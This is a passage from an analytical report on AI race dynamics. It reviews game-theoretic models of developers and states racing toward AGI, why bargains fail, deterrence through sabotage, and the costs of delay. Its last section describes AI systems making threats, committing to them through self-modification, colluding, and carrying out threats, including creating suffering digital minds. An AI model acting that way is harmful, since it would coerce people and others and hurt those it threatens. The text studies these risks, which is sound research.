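Even that average depends partly on an assumption. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, rather than observing how strongly customers reward an early arrival. At that speed, a further month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the hazard externality could explain why developers refuse a month's delay that lowers it by less than 0.75 points, so the contest has to account for the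 rest. If real developers race because they think the danger is small, or because their founders want to be first, this method would still attribute their racing to the contest. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines the contest's share of the incentive to race.

The contest also matters less when AI is less dangerous. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, for an average of 44%. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, the contest is not needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%, though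 those estimates do not assume a full-speed race.

A developer that limits itself alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals also slow down in this case, but with a smaller prize, they can respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

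The most surprising result is that if all development were open source, with every developer publishing its capability findings immediately, they would all voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. No developer could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer would also weigh the full danger against the full benefit of speed, because its research would bring the end of the takeoff forward for all three. In practice, developers publish late and leave much out, and Gan points out that publication would also help foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, not harm from people who misuse published methods.

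### Two states facing a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh do. It models two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes most or all of the benefit if the AGI is safe, but both states suffer equally if it is not.

As in the earlier example of firms racing to AGI, suppose there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100, while a success gives the winner 60 and the loser nothing. If the state that deploys also loses 10 by doing so, its expected payoff is −30, compared with −50 if it lets its rival deploy, so each state hurries to be first.

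The expected loss from disaster, 50, appears in both sums, so it does not affect the choice. With these figures, a state will deploy if a safe AGI is worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If the loss from a disaster is 200 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 220 and the lower one stays at 20. The paper concludes that a smaller disaster, serving as a warning, would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs.

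Fear of disaster can even make states deploy sooner when each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45% chance, the value at which it deploys falls from 20 to 10. If the loss from a disaster would be 200, that value falls to 0.

All of this assumes that if a state waits, its rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, so the disaster cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −50, and the harm from a disaster would count in full against deploying. The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that it describes a race already under way. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also be in the middle of a race, but there a firm that holds back may lead its rival to do the same. The suicide region is best read as describing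 what happens once neither side expects the other to hold back in return.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with another two-state model. Each state either races to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe win.

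They find four strategic situations. The examples in this table follow from their formulas when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. A state that is "well ahead" wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level states, loss of control as bad as a safe win is good |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Level states, loss of control 5 times as bad |
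| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level states, loss of control 10 times as bad |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One state well ahead, loss of control twice as bad |

When neither state is ahead, the Trust situation begins when loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9 times. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both figures, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in one case, because a state is then less certain to gain by racing. In the Subversion example, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause and a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses, and it judges the extra chance to be worth the risk.

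In this model, a bad enough disaster deters a state from racing even when its rival races, because even a small reduction in risk then outweighs everything else. If two evenly matched states both race, the risk of losing control is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still wins about 18% of the time, and does so safely, so the risk falls to about 12%. In the suicide-region model, by contrast, waiting does not reduce the danger at all.

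The states in Roussel and colleagues' model have an easier choice than real ones. When both pause, one of them still wins the full prize, and the payoffs leave out the years spent waiting. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to a race in which both sides take every precaution. Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters, summits and opinion polls since 2023 show growing concern about losing control of AI, which would move states towards a pause. But we can't tell from this evidence whether a government thinks losing control would be 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good.

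### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a new system stays hidden inside a firm for a fixed time, and it doesn't earn money or add to the danger until it is released. A firm can race in secret during that time, and by the time its rival finds out, the rival can no longer catch up.

In the earlier example, with a hazard of 10% a year, the threat of a race after discovery can sustain pacing if systems stay hidden for less than about 5.8 years. With a hazard of 6%, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and it cannot be sustained if systems stay hidden for more than about a year. Below 5%, no amount of openness would make pacing sustainable, and above 15%, pacing is possible however long systems stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators follow their internal research, so that rivals learn of secret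 advances sooner.

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams that know nothing about anyone's skill are never in more danger than teams that know more. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result because the two models differ in what the information reveals and what a developer can do with it. Teams in the 2013 model learn how skilled their rivals are, but each sets its safety level only once, so none can promise to be careful if the others are, and openness about capability can do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness can help because it shows what a rival is doing now, and a firm can respond by punishing a breach or matching a slowdown.

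In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, good monitoring reduces the pressure to rush early in the race, because a state that knows its rival is years away can take more care. Near the end, a lagging state can learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The paper recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the benefit. In its numerical example, if the loser were guaranteed about 45% of the benefit, neither state would deploy before it was in their joint interest.

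Even information about a rival's conduct can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop only permanently and face a danger that lasts until both have stopped. Each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. In one example, the hazard is so high that a race lasts a year on average, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

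If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreed date fails and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A firm gains by stopping first and counting on a willing rival to follow only if the average delay is below about 0.6 years. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though only at intermediate levels of trust. When both firms are known to be rational, faster news always makes stopping first more attractive.

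The time a state has to respond to cheating matters, as well as the quality of its information. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two states, one six months behind the other. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. But both states keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. The less time a state has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last until month 32, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

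*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also promotes secrecy and makes it much harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. If so, a race would make it harder for developers to check on each other when they most need to.

### What delay costs

In most of these models, the harm from delay is lost profit. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model give up growth, and developers in Gan's model discount the future at 3% a year. But a slower takeoff could also lead to more deaths, because about 60 million people die each year and advanced AI might find treatments that would have saved some of them.

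Suppose it would prevent a tenth of all deaths, or 6 million a year. The takeoff lasts 51 months longer under Gan's common rule than in a race, so the delay would lead to about 25 million more deaths. But the rule also lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that saves 5.5 billion lives in expectation. Even if the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the rule would save about 1.7 billion lives in expectation.

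The case for speed is stronger for people who expect AI to prevent more deaths and delay to reduce risk less. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, and the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to make up for them. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, 0.075 points would be enough. Somebody who thinks a year of extra safety work would lower the risk by less than the required amount has good reason to oppose the delay, at least if only people now alive count. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

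The last month of delay under Gan's common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.24 percentage points, which saves about 19 million lives in expectation. About 5 million people die in a month, but they are mostly old or ill, and nearly all the harm from waiting falls on them. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year. If she expected AI to cure her and cared only about her own survival, she would want to stop waiting sooner than Gan's developers would. A healthy 20-year-old would want to wait longer.

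*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the losses from delay recoverable and finite, unlike global ruin. That is fair for postponed economic growth, but the loss is not recoverable for a person who dies before a treatment arrives.

Under Gan's common rule, developers put about 95% of their compute into serving customers, compared with 45% in a race. Users would therefore get more use out of each generation of AI but wait longer for the next one.

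In Gan's model, delay helps only because developers learn about safety in the meantime. A year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard of every later system by 64%. This figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement of how much a strict safety regime could achieve, and nobody has measured it. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a rule shared by all developers would not limit their speed.

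## Why developers who would all gain from a deal fail to reach one

Two rivals who expect to spend heavily on a contest could save the expense by agreeing at the start to roughly the division the contest would have produced. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war, and writers on AI have borrowed many of their answers. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that weigh the costs would ever fight, when some settlement must be better for both.

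He imagined two players who can split $100 if they agree on how. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range. More generally, suppose A would win with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the stake. Both sides then prefer to fighting any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B, a range that widens as the costs of fighting rise.

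For two companies, the counterpart of fighting is an all-out race, with rushed work, duplicated research and added danger. For two states, it could also mean sabotage or war. Even if each side has a fair chance of winning, a deal in the range would still be better for both, so an explanation of why they race has to identify what stops them from finding the deal or trusting it.

### When one side is about to become stronger

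Suppose developers A and B are competing over something worth 100 a year for six years. Either can start a fight, in which each side loses 10 once and the winner takes everything from then on. In the first year, each is equally likely to win. From the second year, A would win 80% of the time, perhaps because its AI will by then be doing most of its research.

If B fights now, it can expect half of 600, less 10, which is 290. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the first year's 100. After that, B could expect only 90 from fighting (a fifth of the remaining 500, less 10), so A has no reason to concede more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 190 to B, so B fights. Each side can then expect 290, although a binding agreement to split everything equally would have given each 300.

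This assumes that A later concedes only what B could get by fighting. But B would fight even if it turned out to be the better bargainer. A could expect 390 from fighting in the second year, so B could get at most 110 of the remaining 500, bringing its total to 210.

The fight in this example wastes only 20 out of 600. Even a much more destructive fight might not deter B, because it would also weaken B's position later. If fighting cost each side 190, B would have no credible threat after the first year, and A would concede nothing. Peace would then be worth 100 to B and fighting now 110, so B would still fight, and each side would get 110 instead of 300.

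Both sides understand the situation correctly. A would gladly promise to share, but both know that it would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, and need not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise afterwards. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

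The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails when the amount one side could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from peace. In the example, the amount A could secure by fighting rises by 100, from 290 in the first year to 390 in the second, while peace saves only 20. If A's chance of winning instead rose by 6 percentage points a year, reaching 80% in the sixth year, B could still count on 210 after the first year. A could then keep the peace by conceding 80 of the first year's 100.

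Developers may therefore find it hardest to make a deal when AI begins to speed up AI research, if that makes capabilities jump. Slower gains leave more room for bargains, which is a reason to pace AI development that is separate from technical safety. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities for this reason, although he is writing about war between humans and AI systems.

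*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others. No other country could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises, so a rival might prefer to go to war before that happened, even if the leading country sincerely offered to share the benefits. The essay suggests that better lie detection might help, as might an AI system that refused to help its own government dominate other countries. The rival would still need a way to check that nobody had retrained the system.

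Companies can sue each other, but a court would struggle to enforce a promise as vague as "develop at a safe pace", and damages might not deter a company that expected to earn trillions from breaking the promise.

A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A developer that hands over AI chips to settle one dispute will likewise be weaker in the next.

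An advantage to moving first can also make a deal impossible to keep. If whoever strikes first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time, striking first is worth $55. Each player then needs at least $55 to refrain from striking, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal, but smaller ones still narrow the range of deals both players would accept. If two developers agreed to pause, whichever secretly resumed work first might gain a lead that the other could never close.

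### When rivals hide what they can do

If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Two rational players with the same information would agree on the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't, or be reasoning badly. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

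Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

An AI developer with a secret breakthrough is in much the same position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it. Rivals know even less when a company keeps its best models for internal use, as the leading companies now do. A company could prove it was ahead by revealing its methods, but its rivals could then copy them. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and understate it to regulators, so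 rivals can't simply believe either kind of statement.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any procedure, including mediation, could guarantee peace between two sides that don't know each other's strength and are free to reject any offer. The strongest version of each side that the other considers possible has some expected chance of winning, and these two chances can add up to more than 100%. A procedure can guarantee peace only if the total harm from fighting, as a share of the stake, is at least as large as the excess over 100%.

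Suppose each of two developers is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. A strong developer beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equally matched developers each win half the time. A strong developer that knows nothing about its rival therefore expects to win 65% of the time. If both are strong, their expectations add up to 130%, so both will accept a deal only if their combined losses from fighting would be at least 30 out of a stake of 100.

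Suppose two developers can either fight over a prize worth 100 or split it. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20, a strong developer values fighting at 45 and will accept an equal split. If it reduces each payoff by only 10, a strong developer values fighting at 55, and two strong developers can't both get 55 out of 100. Offering more to whoever claims to be strong doesn't help, because a weak developer would make the same claim. An outsider could make a deal possible by adding 10 to the prize. A government might do this by offering computing power or contracts to companies that keep to a limit.

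The result shows when some risk of fighting is unavoidable, but not how large the risk is. It also implies that if peace is certain, strong and weak developers must expect the same terms, since otherwise the weak would imitate the strong. A pacing agreement would therefore have to depend on facts that everyone can see, such as the number of chips each company owns, and a company with a secret breakthrough would have to accept the same terms as one without.

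Uncertainty about how much a rival minds fighting is less of an obstacle. If both sides know that the odds are even, each does better with an equal split than by fighting, however little it minds fighting. By this reasoning, knowing how good a rival's models are is more important for developers than knowing how much danger the rival will tolerate.

Private information may matter less in practice than in theory. If a rival bargains hard, a rational government should conclude that the rival may be stronger than it thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way about their chances of victory, and he suspected that misjudgement might be more important. Powell adds that private information explains long wars poorly, because the two sides soon learn each other's strength. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Outside evaluation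 of AI models could likewise leave the harder problem unsolved, since B still fights in the six-year example despite knowing everything about A.

### Prizes that only one developer can win

Most disputes over a prize that seems indivisible, such as being the first developer to build superintelligence, can still be settled, for example by paying the loser. Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

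Powell generalized the point by treating a fight as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Suppose A and B would fight over a prize worth 100, A would win with probability 60%, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Clifton describes a version in which two countries run a simulated war on a system that both trust and let the result settle their dispute.

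A lottery for an indivisible prize may not prevent a fight, because the loser still has its army, or its chips and engineers, and may decide to fight after all. Powell therefore regards indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. Superintelligence poses the same problem. Developers can share the profits and access to the technology, but being first matters so much mainly because the winner might later refuse to share them.

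### When the parties disagree about fairness

Two developers who trusted each other completely and had no secrets would still have to choose among many possible deals. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. If both players choose one plan, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose the other plan, each gets 2. If they choose different plans, neither gets anything. Someone who wants the largest total will choose the first plan, and someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose the second. Maximising the product of the two expected payoffs favours tossing a coin between the plans.

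Researchers trained pairs of AI agents separately on simple games, then matched agents from different pairs. Where there was only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically managed it. Where there were several, agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse with a stranger than with the partner they had trained with, while agents with different ideas of fairness did much worse. In one game, an agent mistook its partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

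Agents that could switch between several ideas of fairness did better, and they failed only when the two agents shared no idea of fairness. But a flexible agent paired with a stubborn one accepted the stubborn one's terms. This gives each side a reason to be stubborn, which is one motive behind commitment races.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that two sides can be completely open about their payoffs and still disagree, because they may use different formulas for a fair division. Suppose a deal would bring two developers a combined gain of 100, but the smaller one could use at most 50 of it. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the larger developer receives about 67 and the smaller one about 33.

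In talks about the pace of AI development, a leading developer might call it fair to freeze everyone's relative position, while one that is behind might want equal limits for all. Each could defend its rule in good faith, even though the rule would favour it. Human negotiators can discuss which rule is fair, but the agents in these experiments could not, so the experiments show how such a failure can happen but not how often it would.

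### Obstacles particular to AI companies

A limit on AI development has to apply to something that others can measure. Chips and electricity are fairly easy to measure, but outsiders find it much harder to tell whether the chips are serving customers or training the next model. A fixed limit on chips also becomes looser over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. A limit on capability would avoid that problem, but Goldstein notes that capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly while data and computing power grow steadily.

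Developers that stay outside an agreement benefit from it too. Suppose each of five developers would lose 10 by slowing down but would reduce the expected loss from disaster by 4 for every developer, including itself. If all five sign an agreement to slow down, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. But if only four sign, the fifth gains 16 without slowing down, while the others gain only 6 each.

The usual remedy is an agreement that takes effect only when every developer has signed. If four of five have signed, the fifth gains nothing by refusing, so it would sign. However, if it refused anyway, the other four would still be better off going ahead without it. They therefore can't credibly commit to dropping the deal, and a developer that foresees this can hold out. The agreement also can't include the signatures of companies that don't exist yet.

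Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint decision to release better products more slowly could look like one. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Each company may still slow down on its own, but this achieves much less than a common rule. Companies face less legal risk in sharing safety research than in agreeing on a pace. A government can remove the obstacle by limiting the pace itself or by exempting such agreements from the law.

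### Payments, mergers and promises to help

Developers would have less reason to race if losing were less bad for them. The best-known proposal for this is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. Signing costs little at first, because the company will probably never have to pay.

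The effect on a race depends on who gets the money. Suppose the winner of a two-team race had to give a third of its prize to the loser, making losing worth half as much as winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the figures used earlier, this payment lowers the probability of disaster from 50% to 33% when each team knows only its own skill. If the winner had to give that third to the public instead, and neither team valued the public's gain, the probability would stay at 50%. The prize would be smaller, but losing would still be worth nothing, so neither team would take more care. A clause that benefits the public therefore slows such a race only to the extent that developers care about the public or expect to share in its gains.

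A windfall clause also depends on the winner keeping its promise when it is richest and most powerful. Payment in advance avoids that problem. In the six-year example, B would keep the peace if A conceded the whole first year and also paid B at least 100 immediately, and A would gain from this deal if it paid less than 120. Few companies have that much cash to spare, but A could pay with its own shares if courts would still protect shareholders after A won.

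Companies, unlike states, can merge. Two companies that merge share everything, so they have no reason to race each other. But the merged company still faces competition from outsiders, competition authorities may block the merger, and customers may pay higher prices.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise addresses the most dangerous part of a race, when two developers are both close to building AGI and each is tempted to skimp on safety.

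A promise to stop competing with the leading developer and help it is weak because the company making the promise decides whether the conditions have been met. A leader has reason to exaggerate how close it is to success, and a rival that would rather continue can doubt the leader's forecast or its values. Such promises could also intensify the early part of a race, since a developer that gets ahead would have its rivals' help and no longer face their competition. Sharing the leader's profits with those who stop would reduce that danger.

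### Threats of sabotage between states

No court can hold great powers to a deal, so some writers look to threats to enforce one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain control of the world through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none gains by trying to take control, and a deal to share the benefits becomes easier to keep.

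In the six-year example, B threatens to keep A's chance of winning at 50%. If the threat is believable, A has nothing to gain from a burst of speed and B has no need to fight in the first year. The proposal therefore addresses the shift in power that makes the bargain fail.

Whether the threat is believable depends partly on the risk of retaliation. If sabotage worked, B could expect an equal share of the last five years, worth 250, instead of 90. That gain of 160 would justify a risk of up to 16% of starting a war in which B lost 1,000. If sabotage worked only half the time, the acceptable risk would fall to 8%. Both sides might be nuclear powers, and the losses from a war between them could far exceed 1,000 on this scale.

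Sabotage is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which it can hardly fail to notice, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, without knowing exactly how close it was. It might wait until the rival was already too strong, or act so early that it attacked ordinary research. Sabotage may also gain only a little time, because the researchers keep their knowledge and may have copies of the model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage also gives every state a reason to hide its most advanced work and disperse its data centres, which makes agreements harder to verify.

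Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can reply that it doesn't require certainty. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rivals had even a moderate chance of wrecking. Supporters can also point out that states can already sabotage each other and might do so without a stated policy, in which case it would be safer to give clear warnings first. These are reasonable arguments for telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke a response, but weaker arguments for relying on sabotage instead of an agreement, since sabotage and an agreement both depend on states being able to see what their rivals are building.

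### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Supporters of racing usually argue from national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to build it before China did. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in no state's self-interest. It questions whether the winner would dominate, and argues that a race would make nuclear relations less stable and safety research less likely to succeed. It also argues that even if the main purpose is to keep a rival from dominating, cooperation and perhaps careful deterrence could achieve this with much less risk of catastrophe.

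No state can choose cooperation by itself. It can only hold back and hope that its rival does the same. Suppose a state assigns a value of 80 to mutual restraint, 70 to racing while its rival holds back, 40 to both racing, and 10 to holding back while its rival races. This is a Stag Hunt. Mutual restraint is the best outcome, as the paper maintains, but the state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do so too.

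That threshold depends on how bad it is to lose. If the winner would not dominate, so that holding back while the rival races is worth 35 instead of 10, the state needs to be only 33% confident. If a race between the two is so dangerous that it is worth less than losing, the state should hold back whatever its rival does. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on estimates of how much power the winner would have over the loser and how likely a race is to end in disaster for both. Inspections matter most when the first estimate is high and the second is moderate.

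All of this treats a state as a single actor that bears the harm from its own decisions. Fearon deliberately set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Company founders and officials may be in a similar position if they would gain wealth or power by winning and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. In the $100 example, if other people paid the $20 on each side, each player would value fighting at $50. Only an equal split would then be as good for both as fighting, and if either player were even slightly overconfident about winning, no split would satisfy both.

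## How a race could end in AI systems carrying out threats

The best-developed argument that racing could lead to an s-risk is about threats between AI systems. If a developer lost its money or independence by losing a race, that would not be an s-risk, and neither would a war between states that killed millions of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts several kinds of deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation.

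The argument has five steps:

1. Racing leaves several powerful AI systems with different goals.
2. Their developers are in too much of a hurry to work out how the systems should bargain.
3. Some of the systems make threats to get what they want.
4. Some of the threats are against what the other side values most, which may include the welfare of people, animals or digital minds.
5. Some of the threateners do what they threatened to do.

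Racing mainly affects how likely the world is to end up with several unprepared systems. In an invented example, racing raises that chance from 20% to 40%, and if such systems exist, there is a 2% chance that one of them carries out a threat of this kind. Racing then raises the overall chance of such a threat being carried out from 0.4% to 0.8%. The first 0.4% is there without any race, so much of the danger could exist even if developers didn't race.

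*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies what can go wrong between AI systems. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, which includes making threats, and systems that ought to compete may collude. The report also describes seven risk factors. One is problems of commitment and trust, and commitment matters most for threats. The others are hidden information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and weak security.

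Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one without being worse for another. This includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Evidence that AI systems get into conflict in this sense is therefore not yet evidence that they would threaten each other.

### Whether racing leaves several unprepared systems

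If the winner of a race takes everything, as many of the models assume, it soon has no equal to bargain with. The argument about threats therefore applies only if the race ends more evenly, or if several developers are powerful for a long time before it ends. Clifton notes that sudden jumps in AI capabilities might make a single dominant actor more likely than gradual progress would.

Slowing down could even make it more likely that several comparable powers emerge, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the leader waits for a rival that has fallen behind. A joint project to build a single system would avoid bargaining between the developers' systems, and Torges leans towards this. But he suspects developers would find it easier to agree on compatible features for separate systems than to merge their teams.

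Haste is more clearly connected to poor preparation. In his March 2021 article, Torges argued that an AI system learns in training to reach agreements with the kinds of counterpart it meets there, and may fail with others. He compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Average offers by Western university students are usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. An offer that is normal in one place could therefore seem insulting in another. Torges regards studies of people from different cultures playing each other as only weak evidence, because the players may simply distrust strangers.

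Developers might also make their systems compatible by accident. If early systems bargained badly with each other, each company could adjust each new release until the problem went away, without understanding its cause. Torges thinks the chance of this depends on how fast and how smoothly AI progresses. In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common rule. With a new release every six months, developers would have three chances to correct these failures in a race and eleven under the rule.

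That is probably the best reason to think racing adds to the danger of threats. The reason is weaker if developers use similar methods and data, or buy the same bargaining software, because their systems might then be compatible from the start. But even systems trained the same way can learn different ideas of fairness because of random differences at the start of training.

### When a threat pays

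Clifton models a threat as a simple game in which a threatener demands something from a target and commits to causing harm if the target refuses. Each cell lists the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener makes a threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the target gives in with probability q, the threatener can expect 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2. Making the threat is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 2/7, or about 29%.

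Once the threatener has committed to carrying out its threat, the target does better by giving in, because it then loses 5 instead of 10. But if everybody knew in advance that the target would always refuse, nobody would gain by threatening it. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which the threatener threatens and the target gives in, and one in which the target would refuse and the threatener makes no threat. If each side acts as if it were in the outcome it prefers, the threatener threatens, the target refuses, and the threat is carried out.

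More generally, if the threatener gains G when the target surrenders and loses C when it carries out the threat, the threat is worth making when the chance of surrender is above C/(G + C). With C at 2, raising G from 5 to 50 lowers that threshold from 29% to about 4%. AI systems that bargain over much larger resources might therefore find it worthwhile to threaten even very stubborn targets. Retaliation raises the threshold. With G at 5, if retaliation increased the threatener's loss from 2 to 20, the threshold would be 80%.

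A threat also has to be believable. Once the target has refused, a threatener that is still free to choose loses 2 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. A target that expects the threatener to back down will refuse, so a rational threatener shouldn't make the threat. Clifton gives several reasons this argument might fail. A threatener that faces many targets may want a reputation for carrying out its threats. People often reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game although it costs them money, and an AI system trained on human behaviour might learn to punish others in the same way. A threatener can also make itself unable to back down.

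AI systems may be unusually good at removing their own option to back down from a threat. A system might modify itself, or hand the decision to another program with fixed instructions, and let its rival inspect the code. The same ability would help it keep promises, so developers will have good commercial reasons to build it. Hammond and colleagues use ransomware to show how promises and threats can support each other. A hacker can extort more if victims are sure they will get their data back after paying.

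Alignment does not rule out threats either. Governments regularly threaten each other, as in nuclear deterrence. An AI system that faithfully served a government might make the same threats more credibly. Developers could forbid their systems to make threats, but a state might not want to give up deterrence while its rivals kept it.

### Threats against the welfare of others

In Clifton's game, the target has reason to give in because the threatened harm is worse for it than the concession. If it would lose only 4 from the harm, it would do better to refuse and bear the loss. A threatener therefore looks for something that the target strongly minds and that takes few resources to do. Against a state, this might be an attack on its cities. Against an AI system built to protect the welfare of sentient beings, it might be the creation of suffering. If digital minds can suffer, anyone with enough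 computing power could create enormous numbers of suffering minds.

An AI system that was indifferent to people would ordinarily have little reason to make them suffer rather than ignore or kill them. But if somebody else wants to prevent that suffering, the system could gain by threatening to cause it, even if it places no value on the suffering itself. A system's concern for others can therefore give its enemies a way to put pressure on it.

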